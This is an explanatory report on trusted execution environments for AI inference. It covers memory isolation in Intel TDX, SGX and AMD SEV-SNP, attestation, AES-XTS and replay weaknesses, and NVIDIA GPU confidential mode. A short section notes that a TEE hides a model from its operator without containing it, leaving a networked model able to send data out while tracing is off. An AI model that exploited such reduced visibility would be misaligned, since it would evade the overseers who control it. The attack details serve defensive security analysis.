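# Trusted execution environments for AI inference: memory isolation, attestation and heartbeat monitoring

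## What trusted execution environments promise in AI inference

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected region of a computer. Other software on the machine, including the operating system, should be unable to read or alter its memory. Processor makers build TEEs into server chips, and cloud companies rent them to customers who want to run sensitive programs on machines they do not own. A TEE can also issue an attestation report, a signed statement identifying the TEE and the software it has loaded, which a remote user can check before sending the TEE any secret data.

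Interest in using TEEs for AI has two sources. People send AI services private material, such as patient records, and would rather the company running the servers could not read it. Trained models are also valuable enough to steal, so their owners want to protect them.

### The gap that encryption leaves

Security engineers distinguish data at rest (on a disk), data in transit (on a network) and data in use (while a processor works on it). Encryption protects the first two well. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how data in use remains exposed in memory because ordinary cloud software decrypts data to process it.

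Inference, the running of a trained model to produce answers, normally requires unencrypted data. The software turns a prompt into numbers and combines them, layer after layer, with the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. This produces a long series of intermediate values and finally an output. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it, would remove this requirement in principle, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judges it too immature for models with hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. The weights, prompt, intermediate values and output therefore all exist in usable form somewhere in the machine, and whoever controls an ordinary machine can read them.

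### Three parties and their secrets

Pattern Labs and Anthropic build their analysis around three parties, none of whom wants to have to trust the other two:

- The model owner trained the model, or adapted it using private data. It wants to hide the weights and the architecture (the layout of the mathematical operations).
- The data owner, usually the end user, wants to hide the prompts and the answers.
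- The service provider runs the hardware. It wants to host the service while assuring the others that it cannot see their weights or data.

Model owners worry that someone who steals a model's weights could run the model without paying to train it. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect model weights, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The thief would also escape any monitoring and restrictions the owner had placed on the model.

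A system can hide either prompts or weights without hiding the other. Suppose the service provider decrypts each prompt before passing it to a TEE that holds the model. The TEE may protect the weights from the provider, but the provider can still read the prompt. To hide the prompt as well, the user has to encrypt it so that only the TEE can decrypt it.

Data owners face a further risk because the model owner may have written the program inside the TEE. Hardware that keeps the service provider out does not stop that program from saving a copy of every prompt for its author. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want data owners to be able to audit the program and confirm that the running version matches the audited source code. Otherwise, data owners must trust the model owner. Where one company both owns the model and runs the servers, it controls both the program and the machine.

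### What counts as a TEE

Confidential computing is usually defined as the protection of data in use by computing in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment" (TEE). This definition comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group within the Linux Foundation. According to the paper, a TEE gives "a level of assurance" that unauthorized parties cannot view the data in use inside it, and cannot add to, remove or alter either that data or the code. Unauthorized parties can include other applications, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access.

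The consortium deliberately chose the modest phrase "a level of assurance." Its stated aim is that reading a TEE's contents should not be "economically or logically viable" for whoever runs the machine, and it concedes that nation states and some academic institutions may judge that viability differently.

The definition of confidential computing includes attestation, but attestation is an optional feature of a TEE, and some TEEs lack it. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, covers only TEEs that can prove to a remote user what code they run, so it leaves out Arm's TrustZone. Only TEEs that can do this are of much use for inference on someone else's servers.

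The host is everything on the machine outside the TEE, including the hypervisor, operating system and administrators. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware (low-level software built into devices) and other software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, it includes the host's operating system and hypervisor as well as the customer's own software. A TEE aims to remove the host from this base. According to ANSSI, that leaves a manufacturer's part (the processor, its memory encryption and its firmware) and a user's part (the software running inside the TEE). The agency adds that the user's part seldom comes entirely from the user, because cloud providers often supply the code that starts the protected machine, and customers cannot always inspect it.

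### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and Nitro

TEEs differ in how much they enclose. Intel's SGX protects part of a single process. The programmer splits an application, putting the sensitive part in an enclave and leaving the rest to deal with the operating system. This keeps the trusted computing base small and easier to review, but it forces developers to restructure their programs and slows down memory-intensive work. ANSSI also notes that SGX lacks support for specialized hardware such as GPUs, on which large models usually run.

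A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine run as a TEE. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. It runs existing software without source code changes, and its protection could be extended to other devices, which makes it better suited to AI. However, its trusted computing base is larger because it includes a complete operating system, and a flaw in that system can undo the protection.

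AWS Nitro Enclaves also isolate a virtual machine, and a paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic lists the Nitro System beside SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP as a hardware technology. However, software in a Nitro enclave gets its attestation document from the hypervisor, and the paper lists a stolen hypervisor key among the ways an attacker could forge one. Customers therefore have to trust Amazon's hypervisor, whereas TDX and SEV-SNP try to remove the need to trust the hypervisor. Amazon promises in its service terms that its operators have no access, and the security firm NCC Group has reviewed the design. That may be good enough for many customers, but they are still relying on a promise from the service provider, which the other designs treat as untrusted.

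### Why anyone should believe the provider

*Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk Bursell gave as the consortium's executive director, explains the need for attestation with an example. Bursell asks a colleague to run a program in a TEE because he doesn't trust the colleague not to tamper with it. The colleague says he used a TEE, but Bursell has no reason to believe him if he didn't trust him with the program.

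Attestation uses three cryptographic tools. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for a message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A nonce is a fresh random number that the checker sends and the signer includes in the signed answer, which shows that the answer is not an old one. In outline, the TEE's hardware hashes the software it has loaded and signs the result, called a measurement, with a key traceable to the chip's manufacturer, so the user relies on the manufacturer's key rather than the provider's word.

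### Hidden is not contained

A TEE protects a workload from its host, whereas a sandbox restricts what a program can do to the host and the network around it. People often confuse the two, which could be a serious mistake for AI.

A TEE hides a model from its operator without containing it. The operator cannot read the model's weights, prompts or working memory, but a model with tools and an open network connection can still send messages, call other services and copy files to any address the network allows. If anything, the operator is less able to notice trouble, because a TEE also switches off the debugging and tracing tools that administrators normally use to look inside a program. The operator still controls whatever sits outside the boundary, such as network filters and the power switch.

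Service providers also need protection from the workloads they host. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* includes this need in what it calls a three-way trust dilemma, since a tenant's workload may carry malicious code or try to break into the host. NVIDIA's design separates each workload from the host by running it in its own lightweight virtual machine, but this separation comes from virtualization, and an ordinary virtual machine provides it too. Limiting network access also requires a mechanism besides the TEE. In the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the program in the TEE can reach the outside world only through one predefined tunnel, and they warn that an overly permissive list of allowed services would weaken this restriction.

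### What nobody promises

Trusted execution environments do not guarantee availability. NVIDIA acknowledges that an operator can refuse to start a confidential workload or shut it down at any time, and the Confidential Computing Consortium puts denial-of-service attacks out of scope. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, customers rely on the platform operator for availability and for launching the machine correctly, but the operator cannot see unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory.

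A TEE does not fix flaws in the software it runs. ANSSI gives the example of a program with a weak password or an exploitable bug, which is just as vulnerable inside a TEE. An attacker can use that weakness to get in without defeating the hardware.

A measurement can establish which model is running but not whether it behaves well, because a model that gives false or dangerous answers has just as valid a hash as one that does not. The term "attestation" can be confusing here. RAND's short guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses it for assurances about a model's performance, fairness and robustness, none of which a signed hash can provide by itself.

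The protection also covers only the copy of the weights inside the TEE. Attackers can still steal an unprotected backup stored elsewhere, or imitate the model by querying it many times.

### What RAND's security levels ask for

Much of the interest in protecting model weights with confidential computing goes back to the 2024 RAND study, which sets out five security levels. A system at Security Level 4 (SL4) can probably thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many state-sponsored groups, while one at Security Level 5 (SL5) could plausibly thwart most of the top-priority operations of the most capable nation states. RAND lists confidential computing as a measure for SL4, with the qualification "when available", and the measure also applies to SL5. The 32 experts interviewed for the study disagreed on much, but many independently raised confidential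 computing as a strategic next step, and others agreed. The study also described the technology as not ready for production in mid-2024, and SL5 as unachievable at the time.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, under the RAND study a TEE at these levels must include protections against physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must originate in the TEE and stay there. The code inside must be specified in advance, audited and signed, so that it uses the weights only as the AI workload requires. This reading is well informed, since the chief executive of Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, co-wrote the RAND study.

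The study's demand for physical protection is the hardest to meet, because vendors have not offered it and the industry's own definition covers it only in part. ANSSI points out that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from the threats they undertake to resist. The Confidential Computing Consortium includes basic physical attacks in its scope, such as monitoring the connections between chips, but excludes those that need long or invasive access to the hardware. ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, but still recommends it as an extra layer of defense. That fits the RAND scheme, in which a TEE would be one of the four independent security layers required at SL4 or the eight required at SL5.

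The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including AI labs, chip providers and national security leaders, who are developing a roadmap and a standard for SL5. NIST (2026) included that effort in a July workshop on AI data center security, which also had a talk on a RAND standard for the less demanding SL3.

### From a valid report to a protected prompt

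A user who receives a valid attestation report wants to conclude that "my prompt is protected now". A model owner wants to conclude the same about weights before releasing the key that decrypts them. Getting from the report to either conclusion takes six premises:

1. The processor keeps the host out of the TEE's memory.
2. The protection extends to the GPU, where most of the model's computation takes place.
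3. Little leaks through side channels, meaning information that a computation gives away by how it runs, such as its timing or its pattern of memory accesses.
4. The report comes from genuine hardware and describes the software that the TEE loaded.
5. The report belongs to the machine at the other end of the connection.
6. What the report says is still true.

The conclusion depends on all six. A flawless processor does not protect a prompt that goes to a different machine. ANSSI notes that a report shows that a TEE exists somewhere, but an attacker could capture the report there and replay it from a machine with no protection. A report can also be authentic, fresh and tied to the right connection while the chip that produced it leaks data.

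The model owner also depends much more than the user on premise 6, that the report is still true. A prompt may pass through the machine in seconds, so a report checked just beforehand has little time to go out of date. Weights may stay in memory for as long as the service runs, perhaps for weeks, and a thief needs to succeed only once in that time.

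## How the processor isolates and encrypts memory

The first premise is that the processor keeps the host out of the TEE's memory. It does this with two mechanisms that people often confuse. Access control stops other software on the machine from reaching the TEE's data. Memory encryption protects the data outside the processor chip, both on its way to the memory modules and while stored in them.

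The processor holds the values it is working on in registers, as plaintext (unencrypted data), and keeps recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the same chip. Data in the caches is also plaintext (Intel, 2026, *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*). Everything else is stored in main memory, on separate chips. The memory controller, the part of the processor that exchanges data with main memory, encrypts data on the way out and decrypts it on the way in. A prompt is therefore unencrypted inside the chip while the processor works on it, and it may remain in a cache for some time afterwards.

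### Why encryption alone would not isolate a workload

The encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts and decrypts data automatically, regardless of which software makes the request. Intel's simplest version, Total Memory Encryption, encrypts all of a computer's main memory with one key. This protects the data if someone steals the memory modules, but it doesn't protect a customer's memory from the hypervisor, because the engine decrypts the data when the hypervisor reads it.

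Giving each virtual machine its own key does not help if the hypervisor can choose which key to use. Intel's multi-key memory encryption lets an ordinary hypervisor do this. Intel concludes that, for confidential computing, memory encryption "by itself is insufficient."

SGX, Intel's older enclave technology, encrypts every enclave on a machine with the same key, according to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025). The processor uses access checks rather than encryption to separate enclaves from one another and from the operating system. All four authors work at Intel, which first published the paper in 2021.

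### One memory read under Intel TDX

TDX depends on the TDX module, a program that Intel writes and signs. The module runs in a special processor mode and manages the confidential virtual machines. The hypervisor still schedules the machines and sets how much memory each one gets, but it has to call the module to change their protected memory.

When the hypervisor requests a new confidential virtual machine, the module has the processor generate a random encryption key for that machine. The key stays inside the encryption engine, where no software can read it. Software refers to the key only by a number, the KeyID.

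Suppose that an inference program inside the virtual machine needs a few of the model's weights. The processor fetches memory in 64-byte pieces called cache lines. Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023), in *Intel TDX Demystified*, trace the path such a request takes. They work at IBM and drew on Intel's public documents and source code. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. The program asks for an address. The virtual machine's own page tables, which are lookup tables for addresses, translate it into a "guest physical address." One bit of this address marks the memory as private or shared. Shared memory is open to the host and carries things like network traffic.
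2. For private memory, the processor uses a further set of page tables to find the real location. The TDX module maintains these tables and the virtual machine's key encrypts them, so the hypervisor cannot quietly redirect the request. The module also records the owner of every page (a block of memory, usually 4 kilobytes) and refuses to give one page to two machines.
3. The resulting physical address carries the virtual machine's KeyID in its upper bits.
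4. If the line is already in a cache, the processor uses the plaintext it finds there.
5. If not, the memory controller fetches the encrypted line, along with an ownership bit stored beside it. The bit is 1 if the last write to that line used a KeyID reserved for TDX, and 0 if it used any other.
6. If the bit is 1, the engine decrypts the line with the key that the KeyID selects, and the plaintext goes into the cache.

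The hypervisor may well know the physical address of the same line, since it supplied the page. If it tries to read the line with the virtual machine's KeyID in the address, the processor raises a page fault, an error that stops the access. According to Intel's white paper on TDX, the processor also aborts any attempt by a device, such as a network card, to read memory using that KeyID.

If the hypervisor instead reads the memory with one of its own KeyIDs, the memory controller finds that the ownership bit is 1 and returns a fixed pattern in place of the data. Cheng and colleagues describe the pattern as all zeros, but according to Intel's 2026 paper it varies between machines. The hypervisor doesn't get even the ciphertext (the encrypted data), so it can't watch it for changes. It also can't use its own KeyID to read plaintext left in a cache, because TDX hardware allows only one version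 of an address in the cache at a time.

Intel's server processors do not check ownership when software overwrites a full line, so a malicious hypervisor can destroy the weights. Its write also resets the line's ownership bit to 0. When the virtual machine next reads that line, the memory controller returns a fixed pattern and marks it as "poisoned," and the TDX module can then shut the virtual machine down permanently. The hypervisor can therefore crash the workload, which TEEs are not designed to prevent, but it cannot feed the workload altered weights without detection.

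### The same read under AMD SEV-SNP

AMD leaves more of the address translation to the hypervisor and then has the processor check the result against the reverse map table, which holds a 16-byte entry for each 4-kilobyte page of memory. For a page that belongs to a confidential virtual machine, the entry identifies the machine and the guest physical address at which the machine should see the page. Software cannot write to this table directly, so the hypervisor has to use special processor instructions to assign pages or take them back.

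AMD (2020), in its white paper *AMD SEV-SNP*, sets out how a read proceeds:

1. The virtual machine's page tables translate the program's address into a guest physical address, and a bit in those tables marks the memory as private or shared.
2. A second set of page tables, under the hypervisor's control, gives the real location.
3. The processor looks up that location in the reverse map table. It checks that the page belongs to this virtual machine, sits at this guest physical address, and has the machine's approval for use. It also checks whether the code making the request has sufficient privileges. If any check fails, the processor denies access and raises an exception.
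4. The memory controller fetches the line and decrypts it with the virtual machine's own key, which software cannot read.

The processor caches the results of recent checks, so it does not repeat step 3 for every read. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, puts the total slowdown from encryption and these checks at about 4% on a standard integer benchmark and 2% on Java and financial benchmarks. It cites AMD for such figures and notes that the slowdown will vary across real workloads.

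The approval mentioned in step 3, which AMD calls validation, guards against an attack that ownership checks would miss. Suppose a virtual machine has stored data at guest address A, in physical page X. A malicious hypervisor assigns another page, Y, to the same virtual machine at address A, then edits its page tables so that A leads to Y. The entry for Y contains the right owner and address, but the page lacks the data the virtual machine wrote. AMD's processor therefore marks every newly assigned page as not validated, and only the virtual machine can change that mark. When the virtual machine tries to use page Y, it gets an exception. Because it has already validated address A, it can detect from the exception that the hypervisor is misbehaving.

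AMD acknowledges that this works only if the virtual machine never validates the same address twice. Part of the protection therefore depends on the operating system inside the virtual machine rather than on the hardware.

The privilege levels in step 3 limit the damage from malware inside the virtual machine, but they add no protection against the host. SEV-SNP lets a virtual machine divide its own software into four levels, so that a small security service at the highest level can keep memory that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot access.

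AMD's processor does not check the reverse map table when the hypervisor reads a private page. It relies on encryption instead, so the hypervisor receives only ciphertext. When the hypervisor tries to write to the page, the processor does check the table, and it blocks the write because the check fails. Intel's processor blocks the hypervisor's reads but allows its writes and detects the damage later.

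AMD's choice has a weakness, because host software that can read ciphertext can look for patterns in it. AMD has since added a feature called Ciphertext Hiding to its Zen 5 server processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports that this feature hides a confidential virtual machine's encrypted data from the hypervisor.

### Registers and trusted firmware

Registers need their own protection because the hypervisor regularly pauses one virtual machine to run another. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read the paused machine's registers. Under TDX, the module saves the registers to encrypted memory and wipes them before handing control back to the hypervisor. The first version of AMD's technology, from 2016, had no equivalent. AMD added register encryption in 2017, and SEV-SNP includes it.

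Both designs also depend on the manufacturer's code. AMD's chips contain a separate small processor whose firmware manages the encryption keys. The firmware also has to set up the reverse map table, because AMD uses entries in that table to protect the table itself (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025, *RMPocalypse*). Intel publishes the source code of the TDX module, but Cheng and colleagues warn that customers still have to trust that the version Intel signed matches the code they reviewed.

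Most of what is publicly known about these mechanisms comes from the companies that sell them. AMD warns at the start of its white paper that the descriptions are goals it "strived to achieve" and that actual products may differ. The design documents establish what the processor is supposed to do when the host misbehaves, but testing is needed to show whether it always does so.

### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

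So far the attacker has been software on the host. To see what happens when someone can get at the memory modules themselves, it helps to separate three properties:

- Confidentiality means that an outsider cannot learn what the TEE has stored.
- Integrity means that an outsider cannot change the stored data without detection.
- Freshness means that the TEE always reads the latest value it wrote, and not an older one that somebody has put back.

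Freshness, the least familiar of the three, protects against replay attacks, in which an attacker replaces current data with an older copy. For example, an inference service might keep a list in memory of users who may query a model. An attacker copies the encrypted list while a certain user is on it, then puts the copy back after the service removes that user. The user regains access, even though the attacker never broke the encryption or forged any data.

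Processors commonly protect integrity with a message authentication code (MAC), a short code computed from the data and a secret key. The processor stores the MAC alongside the data, recomputes it on each read, and checks that the stored and recomputed MACs match. An attacker without the key cannot produce the right MAC for altered data. But a MAC alone does not stop a replay, because an attacker can restore old data along with its old MAC, and the two will match.

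### How early SGX provided all three

The first generations of SGX, on desktop and laptop processors, solved this with counters. Each line of protected memory had a counter that went up with every write, and the processor used the counter in both the encryption and the MAC. *SecScale (2024)*, a paper on extending TEEs to servers, explains that this effectively uses a new key each time the processor encrypts a line. Old ciphertext therefore would not match the current counter.

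There are far too many counters to keep on the chip, so they have to sit in main memory, where an attacker could roll them back too. SGX therefore protected the counters with a tree. Each group of counters had a MAC that also depended on a counter one level up, which belonged to a group with its own MAC, and so on up to a few counters that never left the chip. To replay a single line, an attacker would have to roll back every counter above it, including those on the chip, which were out of reach.

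This scheme is much stronger against physical attackers than what servers use now, but its overhead is a problem when the memory is large.

### What the tree would cost on a server

According to Johnson and colleagues, each extra level of SGX's tree let it protect eight times as much memory. *Streamlining Integrity Tree Updates for Secure Persistent Non-Volatile Memory (2020)* gives each counter's length as 56 bits. Eight counters therefore take up 448 bits of a 64-byte line, which leaves 64 bits for a MAC.

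The lowest level of the tree takes up one-eighth as much space as the data, because one 64-byte line of counters covers eight 64-byte lines of data. The next level takes up an eighth of that, and so on:

1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7, or about 14%

The tree takes up about 18 megabytes for 128 megabytes of protected memory, which hardly matters, but about 73 gigabytes for a server with 512 gigabytes. The MACs for the data itself would take up roughly another 50 to 60 gigabytes if they were also 56 bits long. AMD's reverse map table would take up only 2 gigabytes on that server, but it protects only against host software.

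Speed is a bigger problem than space. If none of the relevant counters are cached, the processor has to fetch a line from each level of the tree stored in main memory before it can verify a single line of data. Going from 128 megabytes to 512 gigabytes multiplies the memory by 4,096, which is 8 × 8 × 8 × 8, so it adds four levels and up to four fetches. Caching helps only when the program keeps returning to the same data. The alternative is to keep more counters on the chip, but their storage would have to grow in proportion to the protected memory, by a factor of 4,096.

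SecScale reports that Intel limited protected memory on these early processors to 128 or 256 megabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times the smaller limit. Language models are also an especially bad fit for the tree, because producing each token can require reading most of the weights from memory, and the tree's extra fetches would slow down generation.

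Johnson and colleagues present dropping the tree as a trade-off between performance and security. They write that without it, encryption adds only a small delay to each memory operation. Chuang and colleagues, who attack the resulting design, also describe a trade-off, in which the server version took a step back from early SGX to increase the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

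Removing the tree also allowed software attacks that Intel had to prevent in other ways. Access checks work on addresses, so they rely on each address leading to its own place in memory. On a complicated server, a bad configuration could make two addresses lead to the same place, and an attacker could then use an unprotected address to reach protected data. The tree would have detected any changes made this way. Server SGX instead marks each protected line with a bit that reveals access from an unprotected address, much like the ownership bit in TDX. If two addresses inside the protected range lead to the same place, the hardware cannot detect it while the machine is running, so trusted firmware checks for this at startup. Firmware also locks the memory configuration to prevent the problem from appearing after the check.

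### AES-XTS and why it repeats itself

In place of counters, Intel's server processors use an encryption method called AES-XTS. AES is a standard cipher that scrambles 16 bytes at a time using a secret key, and XTS is a way of applying it to longer pieces of data so that the result depends on where the data is stored. Adapted to memory, the formula is:

C_j = E(K₁, P_j ⊕ T_j) ⊕ T_j, where T_j = E(K₂, A) ⊗ α^j

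The symbols have the following meanings:

- P_j is a 16-byte block of plaintext, and C_j is the ciphertext it turns into. A 64-byte line contains four blocks, so j runs from 0 to 3.
- E(K, X) is the AES encryption of X with the key K.
- K₁ is the secret key for the data, and K₂ is another secret key, used only for addresses.
- A is the physical address of the line.
- T_j is the "tweak," a 16-byte value that depends on the address and the block's position in the line.
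- ⊕ is XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match.
- ⊗ α^j is a special kind of multiplication (in a finite field with 2¹²⁸ elements, of which α is one fixed element). In practice, it shifts the tweak by one bit for each step of j and applies a fixed correction if a 1 drops off the end. This gives each of the four blocks a different tweak.

To decrypt, the processor reverses these steps. As long as the keys stay the same, the ciphertext depends only on the plaintext and its location.

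A toy example with 4-bit blocks shows this. Address A has the tweak 0011, and address B has the tweak 1001. The cipher turns 0110 into 1010, 0111 into 1101, and 1100 into 0100. A program writes 0101 to address A, replaces it with 0100, and then writes 0101 there again. It then writes 0101 to address B.

| Write | Address | Value | Value ⊕ tweak | After the cipher | Ciphertext (after ⊕ tweak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
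| 1 | A | 0101 | 0110 | 1010 | 1001 |
| 2 | A | 0100 | 0111 | 1101 | 1110 |
| 3 | A | 0101 | 0110 | 1010 | 1001 |
| 4 | B | 0101 | 1100 | 0100 | 1101 |

The first and third writes store the same value at address A, so they produce the same ciphertext. An observer watching that address can tell that the value changed and then changed back, but not what it was. The fourth write stores the same value at address B and produces a different ciphertext, so the observer cannot tell that A and B hold the same value.

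If a block can take only a few possible values, an observer who watches long enough may be able to build a dictionary of which ciphertext stands for which value. Intel acknowledges this and notes that each of the four blocks in a line has its own dictionary. Programmers can defend against it by mixing fresh random data into a sensitive block on every write, though this takes extra storage. Adding random data only once just makes the dictionary bigger.

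How much this matters depends on what is in memory. Weights usually stay the same after loading, so an attacker has few repeated writes to compare. Small secrets that a program keeps rewriting at the same address, such as values it uses while computing a signature, are much better targets. AES-XTS also protects well against an attacker who sees the ciphertext only once, for example by removing the memory modules and analyzing them elsewhere.

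AMD's white paper says that SEV-SNP encrypts the same plaintext differently at different memory locations, but it does not name the encryption mode. Chuang and colleagues observed repeated ciphertext directly on TDX, using an interposer (a device between the processor and a memory module). Their attack on AMD's Zen 5 processors also relied on recognizing ciphertext.

### A cheaper form of integrity

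Intel TDX offers a compromise between the full tree and no physical integrity protection, and can run in one of two modes. In logical integrity mode, it relies on the ownership bit described above, but Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker with direct access to the memory can set both the data and the bit. In cryptographic integrity mode, the processor also stores a 28-bit MAC for each line.

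The MAC fits into spare memory that servers already have for correcting errors, so it uses no extra bandwidth and takes no memory away from programs. This leaves less room for error correction, which makes the machine somewhat less reliable. An attacker who alters a line and guesses the MAC has about a 1 in 268 million chance of being right, and Intel's white paper says that a failed check terminates the virtual machine. Because the MAC depends on the tweak, the check also fails if an attacker copies a line to another address. The MAC also helps against Rowhammer, an attack in which software accesses memory so intensively that bits flip in neighboring cells.

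The MAC check does not catch a replay. If an attacker records a line and its MAC and later restores both at the same address, the check succeeds because the keys, tweak and ciphertext are unchanged. Detecting that the data is out of date requires a value that changes with each write, like SGX's old counters.

According to their makers, all the designs in the table provide confidentiality, integrity and freshness against host software, so the second column shows only how each design does this. The other columns cover an attacker with physical access to the memory.

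| Design | Means of protection against host software | Confidentiality against physical attack | Integrity against physical attack | Freshness against physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early SGX | Access checks, backed up by the tree | Yes (encryption with counters) | Yes (MACs) | Yes (tree of counters) |
| Server SGX | Access checks, a bit marking protected lines, address checks at startup | Partial (AES-XTS) | No | No |
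| TDX, logical integrity | TDX module, protected page tables, ownership bit | Partial (AES-XTS) | No | No |
| TDX, cryptographic integrity | The same, plus a MAC | Partial (AES-XTS) | Partial (28-bit MAC) | No |
| SEV-SNP | Encryption against reads; reverse map table and validation against writes | Partial (AES; covers removed memory modules) | No | No |

Intel has become more cautious about these claims. In an earlier white paper, it said that TDX strengthens defenses against "limited forms" of physical attack, including capturing and modifying memory contents while the machine runs. In the 2026 paper, Intel rates confidentiality against physical attack as only partial in both modes, and claims partial integrity only when the MAC is on. AMD never claimed as much. It treats attacks on a running machine's memory connections as out of scope because they are complex and require considerable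 local access and resources.

Of these designs, early SGX came closest to the physical protection that RAND's higher security levels require, but it could protect only a few hundred megabytes of memory.

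## Extending the isolation to GPUs, and what it costs

The second premise is that the protection extends to the GPU. The GPU has its own processors and memory, and it connects to the rest of the machine through PCIe, the standard connection for add-on cards. TDX and SEV-SNP do not protect the GPU's memory, and on an ordinary server the host can read it.

Confidential mode blocks the host from accessing GPU memory and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA describes the H100, from its Hopper generation, as the first confidential computing GPU. The later Blackwell and Rubin generations also have a confidential mode.

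### Starting the GPU in confidential mode

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper from the manufacturer, describe the start-up sequence. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. The operator turns on confidential mode and restarts the GPU, which runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The GPU raises a firewall that blocks the processor from most of its registers and from the protected part of its memory. It also disables its debugging port and limits the server's remote-management chip to basic health information.
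3. The host starts a confidential virtual machine and assigns the whole GPU to it.
4. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the virtual machine, opens an encrypted session with the GPU's firmware.
5. Software in the virtual machine checks an attestation report from the GPU, and the driver then accepts programs.
6. When the customer has finished, the GPU clears its state before the host removes the virtual machine.

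The session in step 4 uses SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for secure communication with devices. The driver and the firmware agree on a key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side picks a secret number and sends the other a value computed from it. Each then combines its own secret with the value it receives to get the same key, but a host that sees both values cannot feasibly work out the key. The exchange does not by itself prove that the other end is a real GPU, since an impostor could also take part in it, which is why step 5 matters.

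However, customers can skip step 5. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), the driver waits for a setting called the GPU-Ready bit, which the attestation software normally switches on but users can also switch on by hand. A GPU may therefore accept work without having passed any check.

### From prompt to answer

By default, the GPU can reach only the virtual machine's shared memory. The driver therefore uses bounce buffers, which are areas of shared memory that hold only encrypted data. A prompt takes the following path:

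1. Before any prompt arrives, the virtual machine loads the model's weights into its private memory and encrypts them, piece by piece, into a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches and decrypts them. The weights then normally stay in GPU memory for as long as the service runs.
2. The prompt arrives over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. Software there decrypts it into private memory and converts it into tokens.
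3. The driver encrypts the tokens and places the ciphertext in a bounce buffer. The host can copy or damage this ciphertext but cannot read it.
4. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into protected GPU memory.
5. The GPU computes on plaintext. The activations, which are the intermediate values from each layer, pass through its registers, caches and memory. The key-value cache, which stores results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them, grows in GPU memory with each new token.
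6. The GPU encrypts the output tokens and returns them through a bounce buffer. The virtual machine decrypts them, converts them to text and sends the text to the user over the encrypted connection.

The driver and the GPU encrypt this traffic with AES-GCM. Unlike the AES-XTS used for main memory, AES-GCM adds a MAC to each message and mixes a counter into the encryption, so the same message encrypts differently each time. Both ends keep their own count, so the MAC check fails if an attacker resends an old message.

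The link to the GPU therefore has the freshness that server memory lacks. Providing freshness takes much less overhead on the link because messages arrive in order, so a channel needs only one counter at each end.

AES-GCM becomes unsafe if the same key and counter value are used together more than once, so NVIDIA's software can replace the key before the counter runs out. As of August 2025, however, NVIDIA did not support key replacement on Blackwell or in Hopper's multi-GPU mode. For Hopper's multi-GPU mode, it advised shutting down the virtual machine and restarting it to get new keys, which is inconvenient for a service meant to run for weeks.

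### Closed memory or encrypted memory

GPUs for large models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the GPU chip in the same package. NVIDIA's documents are unclear about whether confidential mode encrypts this memory.

Hopper GPUs almost certainly do not encrypt data stored in HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) states that the H100 leaves its HBM unencrypted. The NVIDIA white paper is consistent with this. It describes encryption for everything that enters or leaves the GPU, and its goals for physical protection mention the PCIe connection and the server's main memory but not HBM. However, it refers once to keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories," without saying whether this includes data stored in HBM.

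The evidence conflicts on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their HBM. Chrapek and colleagues write that they do, but had no Blackwell GPU to test. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA states that one Blackwell model, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts its exchanges with its external memory chips, but the entry for the B200, which uses HBM, includes no such statement. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of encrypted paths covers only PCIe transfers, commands to the GPU and links between GPUs. They also assumed the system was secure. The B200's HBM is probably closed but unencrypted, though this is an inference from what NVIDIA leaves out.

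StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the rack-sized Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts data in transit on every bus. That does not establish whether data stored in HBM is also encrypted.

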